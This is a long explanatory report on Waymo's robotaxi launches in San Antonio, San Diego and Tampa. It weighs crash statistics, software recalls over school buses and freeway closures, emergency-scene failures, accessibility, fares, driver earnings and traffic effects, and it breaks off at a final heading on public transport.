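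The best reason to expect similar results is that Waymo's injury crash rate varies little from place to place. It was between 0.52 and 0.86 crashes per million miles in all five cities, even though the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. If a new city combined Waymo's highest rate, from Los Angeles, with the lowest human rate, from Phoenix, Waymo would still have 56% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

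The overall reduction has also held steady as Waymo has expanded. It was 82% for injury crashes in the release covering 2025, according to Waymo, and again in the two releases since. Some of that stability comes from each release including all the earlier miles. But subtracting the March totals from the June ones leaves about 160 expected injury crashes and 28 actual ones for the latest three months, a reduction of roughly 80% to 85%. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions.

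Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts service later. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data system could not keep track of a large expansion.

Jang's pricing study estimated the crash rate in a new city before Waymo had any local record there. The model gives more weight to cities with similar roads, traffic and population. For Denver, which opened to its first riders on the same day as San Diego and Tampa, the 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 reported crashes per million miles. For Miami it was 0.05 to 11.3, so the top of the range was more than 200 times the bottom.

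Those ranges probably exaggerate the uncertainty about injuries. Jang counted all crashes reported to NHTSA, including minor ones, and had data from only four cities. The central predictions also look too low, at about one crash per million miles, compared with 2.9 to 10.2 in the four cities. Jang's more useful result is that an insurer cannot price coverage precisely in a new city from Waymo's record elsewhere.

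Of the three cities, San Antonio has the closest match in Waymo's data. Austin is about 80 miles away and has the same state traffic laws, and Waymo's cars there had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also appears to use the Jaguar in San Antonio, the model that has driven most of the 271 million miles. The main doubt is heavy rain, because Austin's average does not show whether Waymo has fixed the fault that put a car in Salado Creek.

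The closest comparison for San Diego is Los Angeles, which has a similar climate and the same state traffic laws. Waymo's cars there had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo uses a newer vehicle, the Ojai, in San Diego. The company had driven nearly 200 million miles before the Ojai's sixth-generation system began driving without a human, so the older system drove at least 70% of the miles in the safety record. The newer system may well be better, but Waymo does not publish separate crash rates for the two, so there is no way to confirm this from its published figures.

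Tampa is the hardest of the three to judge. The data include no Florida city, although Waymo's cars have carried passengers in Miami and Orlando for months. Atlanta has similar summer thunderstorms, but its record is the shortest of the five. Any safety estimate for Tampa riders therefore relies on data from other states, and it is more uncertain because it is unclear which vehicles Waymo uses there.

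## Which failures do the crash figures leave out?

Waymo's crash figures leave out mistakes that do not end in a collision. Its cars have driven past school buses while children were boarding, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked firefighters, usually without hitting anyone. Waymo updated its fleet's software to handle school buses and freeway closures, but similar incidents followed both updates. Public rides in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa do not use freeways, but the cars share the streets with school buses and fire engines.

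### How can a car crash rarely and still break the rules?

Crash figures leave out mistakes that don't end in a collision, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus while the children are still on the pavement. Austin's school district counted 24 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo's cars in about five months. Assuming, purely for illustration, that one pass in 1,000 leads to a collision, the expected number of collisions from those passes would be 0.024, so a clean crash record would provide almost no information about the problem. Waymo's figures for Austin imply only about 11 injury crashes in all its driving there up to June 2026.

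A car that blocks the road may not add to the crash figures. If it gets stuck outside a fire station, it is unlikely to hit anything, but a patient several streets away may suffer because an ambulance arrives late.

Waymo's cars share their software, so a scene that confuses one car will probably confuse the next. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 of them by hand, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written site that cites TechCrunch.

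About 98% of human drivers ticketed for passing an Austin school bus in the autumn term did not get a second ticket, a school police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Comparing them with Waymo is a little unfair, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. But a ticket gives an individual driver a reason to change immediately, while Waymo's cars will keep making the same mistake until engineers change the software, which changes every car at once, for better or worse.

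### School buses

The school bus fault arrived in a software update dated 20 August 2025, which most of Waymo's fleet had by mid-September. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. The update changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

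#### How did the fault come to light?

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events.

By then the problem was public. When NHTSA opened an investigation that month, it described a Waymo in Atlanta that had stopped for a bus, then driven around the front of it and along its left side while students were getting off. The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, so a district without such cameras might never have noticed the problem.

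Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a corrective update ahead of its normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. On 2 December, the company decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

#### Did the violations stop?

In a November 2025 letter, Austin ISD, the school district, counted 19 times since the start of the school year that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus, or about 1.5 a week. Five of these came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates meant to prevent them were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

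The district asked Waymo on 20 November to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. It said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo tested its cars with the district's buses in December. But three more violations followed that month and another on 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

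The January case had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

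The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain this mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the NTSB mentions no automated system in any of them.

#### Did the update help at all?

Austin's count of violations rose by five in the about eight weeks after the November letter, a period that included the Christmas holiday. That is roughly half the earlier rate. The update probably removed one cause of the violations and left others.

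On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update could still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it is much longer. If the cars had 14 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and then one every three weeks, they would have had about 17 in the following year. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost 80%. The fleet also roughly doubled its weekly mileage over that year, so NHTSA will need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

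This recall is most relevant to San Antonio. The cars there are probably Jaguars with the fifth-generation system, which the recall covers, and they must obey the same Texas school bus law as the cars in Austin. The recall does not cover the sixth-generation system in San Diego's Ojais, but those vehicles were not yet driving without a human when the fault appeared, so their absence from the recall is no evidence that they handle school buses better. The recall's relevance to Tampa depends partly on which vehicles Waymo uses there.

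### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the cases the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

These measures did not prevent another kind of failure a month later. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted that one Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

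In recall filing 26E035, Waymo gave NHTSA two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car avoiding a slow lorry, for example, might treat a gap in the cones as the safer path.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started updating them on 16 June and finished on 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents and 11 weeks after the first one in Phoenix. The new software helped the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them, and gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

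Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but it did not announce the return of public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix, until the end of July. The June driving was presumably without paying passengers.

#### What happened after the update?

On 5 November, about three months after the public rides resumed, three Waymos again entered an active construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them.

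California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban took effect on 11 November, but the department did not announce it until 17 November. A department spokesman said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

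Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The department has set no date for a decision.

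On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Another report put the number of recalled vehicles at 3,871, but that may be a mistake because it matches the total from the June recall.

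#### Do the three cities have freeway rides?

Before Waymo paused freeway rides, it offered them only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The pause took nothing away from riders in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, but it will probably delay the faster trips that freeways allow. Freeway rides in San Diego also require California to lift its ban.

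The recall for junctions with manual traffic control currently matters more in these cities. Police often direct cars by hand after big events, and the original service areas include Tampa's football stadium and ice hockey arena and San Antonio's Frost Bank Center. Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for this fault.

### Emergency vehicles

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA said it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

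Morrison told the companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said the agency would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Some headlines misreported this as a July deadline for fixing the cars. The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that Waymo was the real target. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation, and Morrison specified no penalties.

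Morrison wrote that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and that a car which could not handle them had a "functional insufficiency".

#### What was the evidence?

TechCrunch had found at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo themselves, including one involving an officer on the way to a mass shooting, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Later, after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats in Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews, according to body camera footage described in DeLatte (2026), *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*.

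City officials had also complained directly to NHTSA. San Francisco's head of emergency management spoke of "backsliding", and its fire chief said that Waymos were often blocking fire stations and that "their default is to freeze." Austin's emergency workers had similar trouble, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, askhoma's repost of a WIRED article. These people see the failures and have less reason to notice the cars that pull over properly, so their accounts do not give a failure rate.

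Waymo declined to comment to Axios. Elsewhere, a spokesperson replied that its cars encountered active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone, according to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*. That figure is useful context, but readers also need the number of failures. If the cars handled 99.99% of those encounters well, five a week would still go wrong.

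It is unclear what Waymo promised at the meetings with NHTSA. The November recall, which came 19 weeks after the letter, deals with only part of the problem. It covers manual traffic control, such as an officer waving cars through a junction, but not cars that stop in front of fire stations.

The three cities have different ways to respond. In San Diego, emergency officials can order all driverless cars to leave an area and stay out until an incident is over. A company that disobeys may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency crews in San Antonio can use the plan Waymo filed with the state, and crews in Tampa can use their training with the company.

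### What have local officials reported since the launches?

The clearest case so far is from downtown San Diego, where a driverless Waymo got stuck on the trolley tracks on 17 November at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station. The crossing gates were down and the warning lights were flashing as a train approached. The car reversed through a gate arm to get off the tracks, damaging the arm, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. There was no report of a train hitting the car.

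Once the car was on the tracks, breaking the gate was probably better than staying there. The mistake was stopping on the crossing, and it is unclear why the car did so. The damaged gate may make this a reportable crash, but it would not count in the injury comparisons because no injury was reported.

San Diego's transit agency had warned about stalled cars on its tracks ten months earlier, when it protested Waymo's expansion. The day after the incident, local transport officials again called for more local control, citing the trolley crossing and the freeway ban (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The city council had already asked for more safeguards in mid-September, two weeks after the first public rides (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). News reports had also described driverless cars obstructing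 emergency crews, though not necessarily in San Diego.

San Antonio's police, fire and school officials do not seem to have made similar complaints publicly. But the city has had only a few dozen cars and a five-month gap in passenger service, so rare failures have had less chance to occur there than in Austin or San Francisco. It is unclear whether Tampa's officials have had any trouble.

### Is fast correction good enough?

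The argument in Waymo's favour is that it can change every car within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers, including those who also passed the Austin school bus in January. Waymo also detected the first known school bus case through its own monitoring and corrected that fault before anyone was hurt.

But Waymo's quick updates have not always worked. School bus violations continued in Austin, and cars drove into closed freeway lanes again within months of an update meant to prevent it. An ordinary update had introduced the school bus fault, so Waymo's checks before release had missed it. Children, road workers and emergency crews were exposed to the mistakes in the meantime.

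Someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo has good reason to give the low injury rate more weight than a few dozen traffic violations. The average rate is less helpful to a school or a fire department, because their problem is one particular mistake that may happen again.

They also have little say in how much of that risk to accept. Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause during school travel hours, and Waymo was free to refuse. Texas bars local rules on how automated vehicles operate, so a San Antonio school district in the same position could ask for a pause but would have little power to require one.

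## What does the service change for riders, paid drivers and public transport?

People who cannot drive probably gain the most from the October opening, as long as they can reach the car and get in without help. Paid drivers have probably lost little work to San Antonio's few dozen robotaxis, but there are early signs of pressure on drivers' pay in cities with larger fleets. Estimates of the effect on buses and trolleys are mostly guesswork, because there is little data on how many riders switch from them to robotaxis.

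### Who can get around more easily?

Waymo's October announcement included statements from two local charities. Bob Kelly, founder of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation, called transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults". Scott Young, board chair of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, which serves people in Tampa, said many of its clients lose their sight later in life and then depend on family and friends for lifts. With Waymo, he said, "they get their independence back". Waymo chose both statements, and neither man said how many older or blind people use the cars.

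Uber and Lyft already carry people who cannot drive, but Waymo does it without a driver, which matters a lot to some passengers. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas told the company that blind people could now order a ride with confidence that the car would take their guide dogs. American law already requires human drivers to accept guide dogs, but some still refuse.

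Other passengers rely on a taxi driver to ring the doorbell, offer an arm on the steps, fold a wheelchair into the boot or point out the right entrance to a clinic. A robotaxi can do none of this, and remote staff can only talk to the passenger.

*Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), which the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board presented to the city in March, calls for at least 10% of the fleet to be wheelchair-accessible at all hours, with waits similar to those for other cars. The board also wanted rides for people who need help getting in and out or securing a mobility device. It worried that older people who struggle with smartphones could be stranded when the app fails.

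Waymo didn't mention wheelchair-accessible cars or help getting to the door in its October announcement. The handle and braille in the Ojai help people who can walk to the car and climb in, but someone who has to stay in a wheelchair needs a ramp and a way to secure the chair.

Even the board's 10% might not make waits equal. The distance to the nearest free car grows with the square root of the area each car covers. If one car in ten had a ramp and those cars were as busy as the others, the nearest free one would be about three times as far away. To make waits equal, Waymo would have to reserve some accessible cars for the people who need them, and those cars would earn less.

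Waymo's supporters can fairly reply that wheelchair access is also poor in existing services. The board itself describes access in San Diego's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts as "severely limited and unreliable". But robotaxis could make this worse if they take the easy trips and push accessible taxis out of business. The service could therefore help a blind person in Tampa but leave a wheelchair user in San Diego worse off.

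### Is a Waymo cheaper or quicker than an Uber?

The best price data come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected fares twice. The first round compared requests for the same routes at the same times from 25 March to 25 April 2025, according to CleanTechnica. The second covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives the fares from the second round.

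| Service | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −4% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13%, and its premium over Lyft fell from 41% to 27%. Sherwood News reported that the premium nearly disappeared on longer trips. The price gap with Uber narrowed by $2.63, of which 74 cents came from Waymo's price cut and the rest from Uber's price increase. Some of Uber's increase may be seasonal, since the second round of price data included Thanksgiving and New Year's Eve.

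A 13% tip would raise the price of an Uber ride to about that of a Waymo, although Lyft would still usually be cheaper. Some riders will also pay more to be alone. In Obi's 2025 survey, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. That figure probably overstates Waymo's wider appeal, because people who dislike the idea of a robotaxi are less likely to have tried one.

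Obi also found that Waymo's cars took an average of 5.7 minutes to arrive in the winter round, up from 4.3 minutes the previous spring. Lyft's took 5.1 minutes and Uber's just over three. Yet Sherwood News reported that Waymo's waits outside busy periods had fallen and were often similar to its rivals'. Either waits in busy periods got longer or adding the South Bay raised the average.

These figures don't cover San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, and San Antonio has far fewer cars than the roughly 1,000 Waymo had in the Bay Area during the second round. If San Antonio had 50 cars spread at random over 60 square miles, averaging 20 mph to a pickup, the nearest would arrive in about three minutes when 25 were free. It would take nearly seven minutes when five were free, and when none were, the rider would wait for someone else's trip to end. So a San Antonio rider may get a car quickly on a Tuesday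 morning but wait a long time after a basketball game.

The cars stay off freeways, so someone catching a flight from San Antonio should compare arrival times as well as fares in both apps.

### Teenagers in San Antonio

On 2 December 2026, seven weeks after the service opened to everyone, Waymo began letting San Antonio teenagers ride on their own (Dutta, 2026, *San Antonio teens can now open their own Waymo accounts*). Houston teenagers got the same option that day, and the minimum age there is 13 (Barbee, 2026, *Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston*).

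San Antonio's terms for teen accounts are probably the same as those Waymo published for Nashville in September. Under those terms, riders aged 13 to 17 need an account linked to a parent's or guardian's. The parent or guardian can follow the trip and gets the receipt, and specially trained support staff handle problems. Teenagers in San Diego cannot have these accounts because account holders in California must be at least 18. It is unclear when teenagers in Tampa will get them.

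The obvious benefit for parents is saved time. Waymo also cites a study it ran with the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley and the Legacy Institute, in which young people used its cars to commute to summer internships. The share reporting stress fell from 86% to 43%. Waymo's summary doesn't include the number of participants or a comparison group. The drop may partly reflect interns settling into their jobs, and any reliable transport might have helped as much.

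When teenagers ride alone in a driverless car, there is also no adult to make them sit down. On 19 June, a witness saw several young people hanging out of the windows of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica, one of whom looked eight or nine years old. *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Waymo suspended the account used for the ride. A suspension comes too late to stop the stunt. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, Waymo and the parent can at least see who ordered the car.

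Whether the rides make teenagers safer depends on what they replace. A 16-year-old is probably safer taking a Waymo home than riding with a newly licensed friend. But switching from a school bus to a Waymo probably doesn't make a 13-year-old safer, since school buses are among the safest vehicles on the road.

### How many people drive for a living in the three cities?

No good local count of paid drivers exists, so any estimate is rough. More than 1.2 million people across the United States worked in taxis and ride-hailing in 2019, up from about 200,000 in 2013, according to *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The 2019 figure is about 3.7 for every 1,000 residents. The same rate would give about 10,000 drivers in greater San Antonio and 12,000 each in the San Diego and Tampa Bay areas, or about 34,000 altogether.

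McCullough, Dolber and colleagues report that 1.3 million Californians drove for ride-hailing and food delivery companies in 2020–21. San Diego County's share by population would be about 110,000, much higher than the previous estimate. But the statewide total includes people who only delivered meals, which Waymo's passenger service does not threaten, so the lower estimate is more useful here.

Most Uber and Lyft drivers do not drive full time. Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025) reports that Uber drivers earned an average of $513 a week at about $23 an hour, which implies about 22 hours of work. Lyft drivers earned an average of $318 a week for 14 hours of work.

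In San Antonio, 50 Waymo cars would provide about 6,500 rides a week at the company's national average of about 130 per car. If a human driver completes two trips an hour, those rides equal the work of about 150 typical Uber drivers, or 1.5% of the area's estimated 10,000. A fleet of 300 cars would do the work of nearly 900 drivers. Both figures assume that every passenger would otherwise have paid a human driver, so the actual loss of work would probably be smaller.

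### What has happened to drivers in other robotaxi cities?

Gridwise, which tracks gig workers' trips and earnings, has the most detailed data. In April 2025 it told Axios that robotaxis had not affected drivers much in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix, but its later results are mixed.

| Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | down 3.8% to 6.9% in four cities | up 1.0% |
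| Trips per hour, year-on-year change, data to end of 2025 | down 5.3% | down 2.6% |
| Share of the fare kept by Uber or Lyft, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | down 17.6% | up 6.9% |
| Bonus pay per trip, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | up 186% | up 41% |

The hourly pay figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, which reports the largest fall in San Francisco and the smallest in Phoenix. Gridwise Analytics (2026) supplied the trip figures. The extra decline in robotaxi cities is small over a working week. A driver who usually completes two trips an hour would lose about one more trip every 18 hours.

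The newest data suggest that competition from Waymo has reduced what Uber and Lyft keep from each trip. In San Francisco, their median fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64 between spring 2024 and spring 2026, while the median price for riders stayed at $16.95. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The platforms may have to accept a lower fee to keep both riders and drivers.

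Drivers seem to have fared worse in Los Angeles, where they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). They may have earned less simply because they worked fewer hours, and they may have cut their hours because passengers were scarce or because they found something better to do.

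Something besides Waymo probably explains part of the trouble for drivers in Los Angeles. If robotaxis were the main cause, drivers should do worst where people use them most, but drivers' earnings rose in San Francisco, where robotaxis are more widely used. By October 2025, more people there were ordering Waymos than Lyfts, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025). In Los Angeles County, only a small minority of residents used such services when USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California, surveyed 1,280 people in early 2026. Gridwise also cautions that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes.

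Some of San Francisco's 16% rise in driver pay would probably have happened anyway, since pay reached a seven-year high nationally in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. The average would also rise if the lowest earners quit, even if none of the remaining drivers earned more.

Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, found that after Uber arrived, low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade, while high earners mostly stayed. Earnings fell for both groups in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, and fell less or not at all in more heavily regulated ones. Uber's growth also created work for many new drivers. Because a robotaxi fleet has no drivers, the people it displaces can't switch to driving for it, as many taxi drivers did with Uber.

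#### Forecasts

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects that robots could provide most rides within 20 years (Angelo, 2026, *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*). S&P Global, a financial research company, estimates that robotaxis may not overtake human drivers in the United States until about 2041, Gridwise Analytics reported.

S&P also thinks that a profitable large-scale service would have to charge about $1 a mile, compared with $3.25 for ride-hailing with human drivers. Prices that low would threaten drivers far more than today's service does, but Waymo was still charging more than Uber in the latest Bay Area data. Because the forecast depends on such a large price cut, it is of little use for predicting what a driver in Tampa will earn next year.

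### Do the fleets create enough jobs to replace the lost work?

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge and repair them, answer passengers and deal with breakdowns. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, argues that removing the driver splits the work into new roles. Salvador (2026) describes similar research in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars.

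The number of jobs is probably much smaller. Keeping 70 remote agents on duty around the clock for 3,000 cars takes about four full-time workers per post, or roughly 300 people. That is one worker for every ten cars, so San Antonio's 50 cars would support five such jobs, which might not be in Texas.

Depot work is more likely to be local, but it is unclear how many people Waymo and its contractors employ in the three cities or what they earn. Human drivers would need about 3,250 hours a week to provide the 6,500 weekly rides in the San Antonio example, equal to 81 full-time jobs. Matching that number would take about one and a half full-time depot workers per car. Employing that many people would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver, so depot jobs are unlikely to replace driving jobs one for one.

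An Uber driver pays for the car, fuel and repairs out of that $23 an hour, but can log off to collect a child from school. A depot cleaner doesn't have these expenses and may get a steadier wage, but has to turn up for shifts. Someone who drives 15 hours a week around another job may not find depot work a workable substitute.

### What do drivers want, and what do the companies answer?

Drivers in Atlanta have made the most detailed demands. In August, their union asked the city council for a 50-cent to $1 charge per robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced workers, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The union also wanted limits on fleets, more data and a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union, argued companies that profit from replacing workers should help them find other work.

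The union has only anecdotes and screenshots to support its members' reports of lower pay and longer gaps between rides, and Ramsey acknowledged that the cost of petrol and insurance could be partly to blame. Atlanta was not among the three robotaxi cities where Gridwise Analytics found falling hourly pay through 2025. Khosrowshahi says Uber's drivers in Atlanta and Austin are making more money, partly because the company is recruiting fewer of them. Slower recruitment protects existing drivers but leaves fewer openings for new ones.

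Waymo responds that robotaxis will create new jobs, and it has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. At 500,000 rides a week, the union's proposed charge would raise $13 million to $26 million a year if it applied to every Waymo ride in the country, so the fund is worth about a year of the charge. Unlike a fixed fund, the charge would raise more as the fleet grew. The argument for the charge doesn't depend on proving that pay has already fallen, because a fund set up after drivers lose their income would arrive late.

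San Antonio and Tampa could not adopt the proposal because state law bars cities from charging robotaxis a special fee. Drivers there would have to persuade their state legislatures instead.

#### San Diego's taxi trade

Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, warned that many professional drivers would lose their main source of income, the Times of San Diego (2025) reported. In January, the paper quoted Councilman Sean Elo-Rivera as saying that taxi owners "jump through endless hoops" while companies like Waymo get a "20-day desk review".

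California's utilities commission later spent 198 days on Waymo's request, so the second half of that comparison turned out to be wrong. The complaint about unequal regulation is stronger, because cab owners pay for permits and inspections that the local regulator cannot require of Waymo.

The same union once led the effort to lift San Diego's cap on taxi permits so that more drivers could own their cabs. Under the cap, owners could resell their permits for more than $140,000, according to the Institute for Justice, a law group that campaigns against such limits. Lifting it moved income from permit holders to drivers. Waymo could say that it wants the same freedom to compete, but a robotaxi moves income from drivers to Waymo and, if fares fall, to passengers.

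### Do robotaxis add traffic?

Robotaxis probably add to traffic, because they drive so far with nobody inside. Over 18 months in California, Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles, nearly half of them without a passenger, and the average trip was about 3.9 miles. Hatlestad (2026) cites these figures in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an argument against robotaxis written for San Diego 350 Climate Action, a local campaign group.

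At that rate, each 3.9-mile ride involves nearly eight miles of driving. The net increase in traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. A ride that replaces a trip in the passenger's own car roughly doubles the distance driven. One that replaces an Uber adds much less, because human drivers also drive without passengers between fares. One that replaces a bus ride adds all of those miles, since the bus runs anyway.

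For now, the service accounts for very little driving. Fifty cars at Waymo's average mileage would drive about 7,500 miles a day in San Antonio. If the city's 1.5 million residents average 25 miles a day by car, that is 0.02% of the total. Drivers are more likely to notice a robotaxi stopped in a lane than the extra mileage.

Where the cars wait between trips would matter with a much larger fleet. Researchers at the University of California's Irvine and Berkeley campuses simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When the cars were not allowed to wait at the kerb, they circled, and the fleet drove about 351,000 miles a day.

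*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) gives two conflicting figures for how waiting at the kerb affects robotaxi mileage. The article says kerb waiting cut mileage by nearly 60%, but Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, said that banning it increased mileage by 60%. A 60% cut would leave only 2.1 miles of driving per trip, including the drive to the pickup. A 60% increase implies 3.2 miles without the ban, which seems more realistic for a city where many rides are short.

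Waymo suggested the study and helped design the experiments, although Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and used no Waymo data. The company has an interest in free kerb space, but Hyland said the direction of the result was never in doubt, because a car with nowhere to stop has to keep moving. The simulation did not cover the harder decision for a city, which is whether to give the space to robotaxis instead of deliveries, bicycles or residents' cars.

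Waymo's cars are electric, which cuts exhaust fumes but not traffic. Hatlestad notes that California's climate plan calls for 25% less driving per person by 2030 than in 2019, and that electric cars still wear down tyres and hold up buses. University of Maryland researchers also warn that robotaxi growth could increase congestion and waiting times (Maryland Smith, *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis*, 2026).

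### Will riders leave the bus or connect to it?

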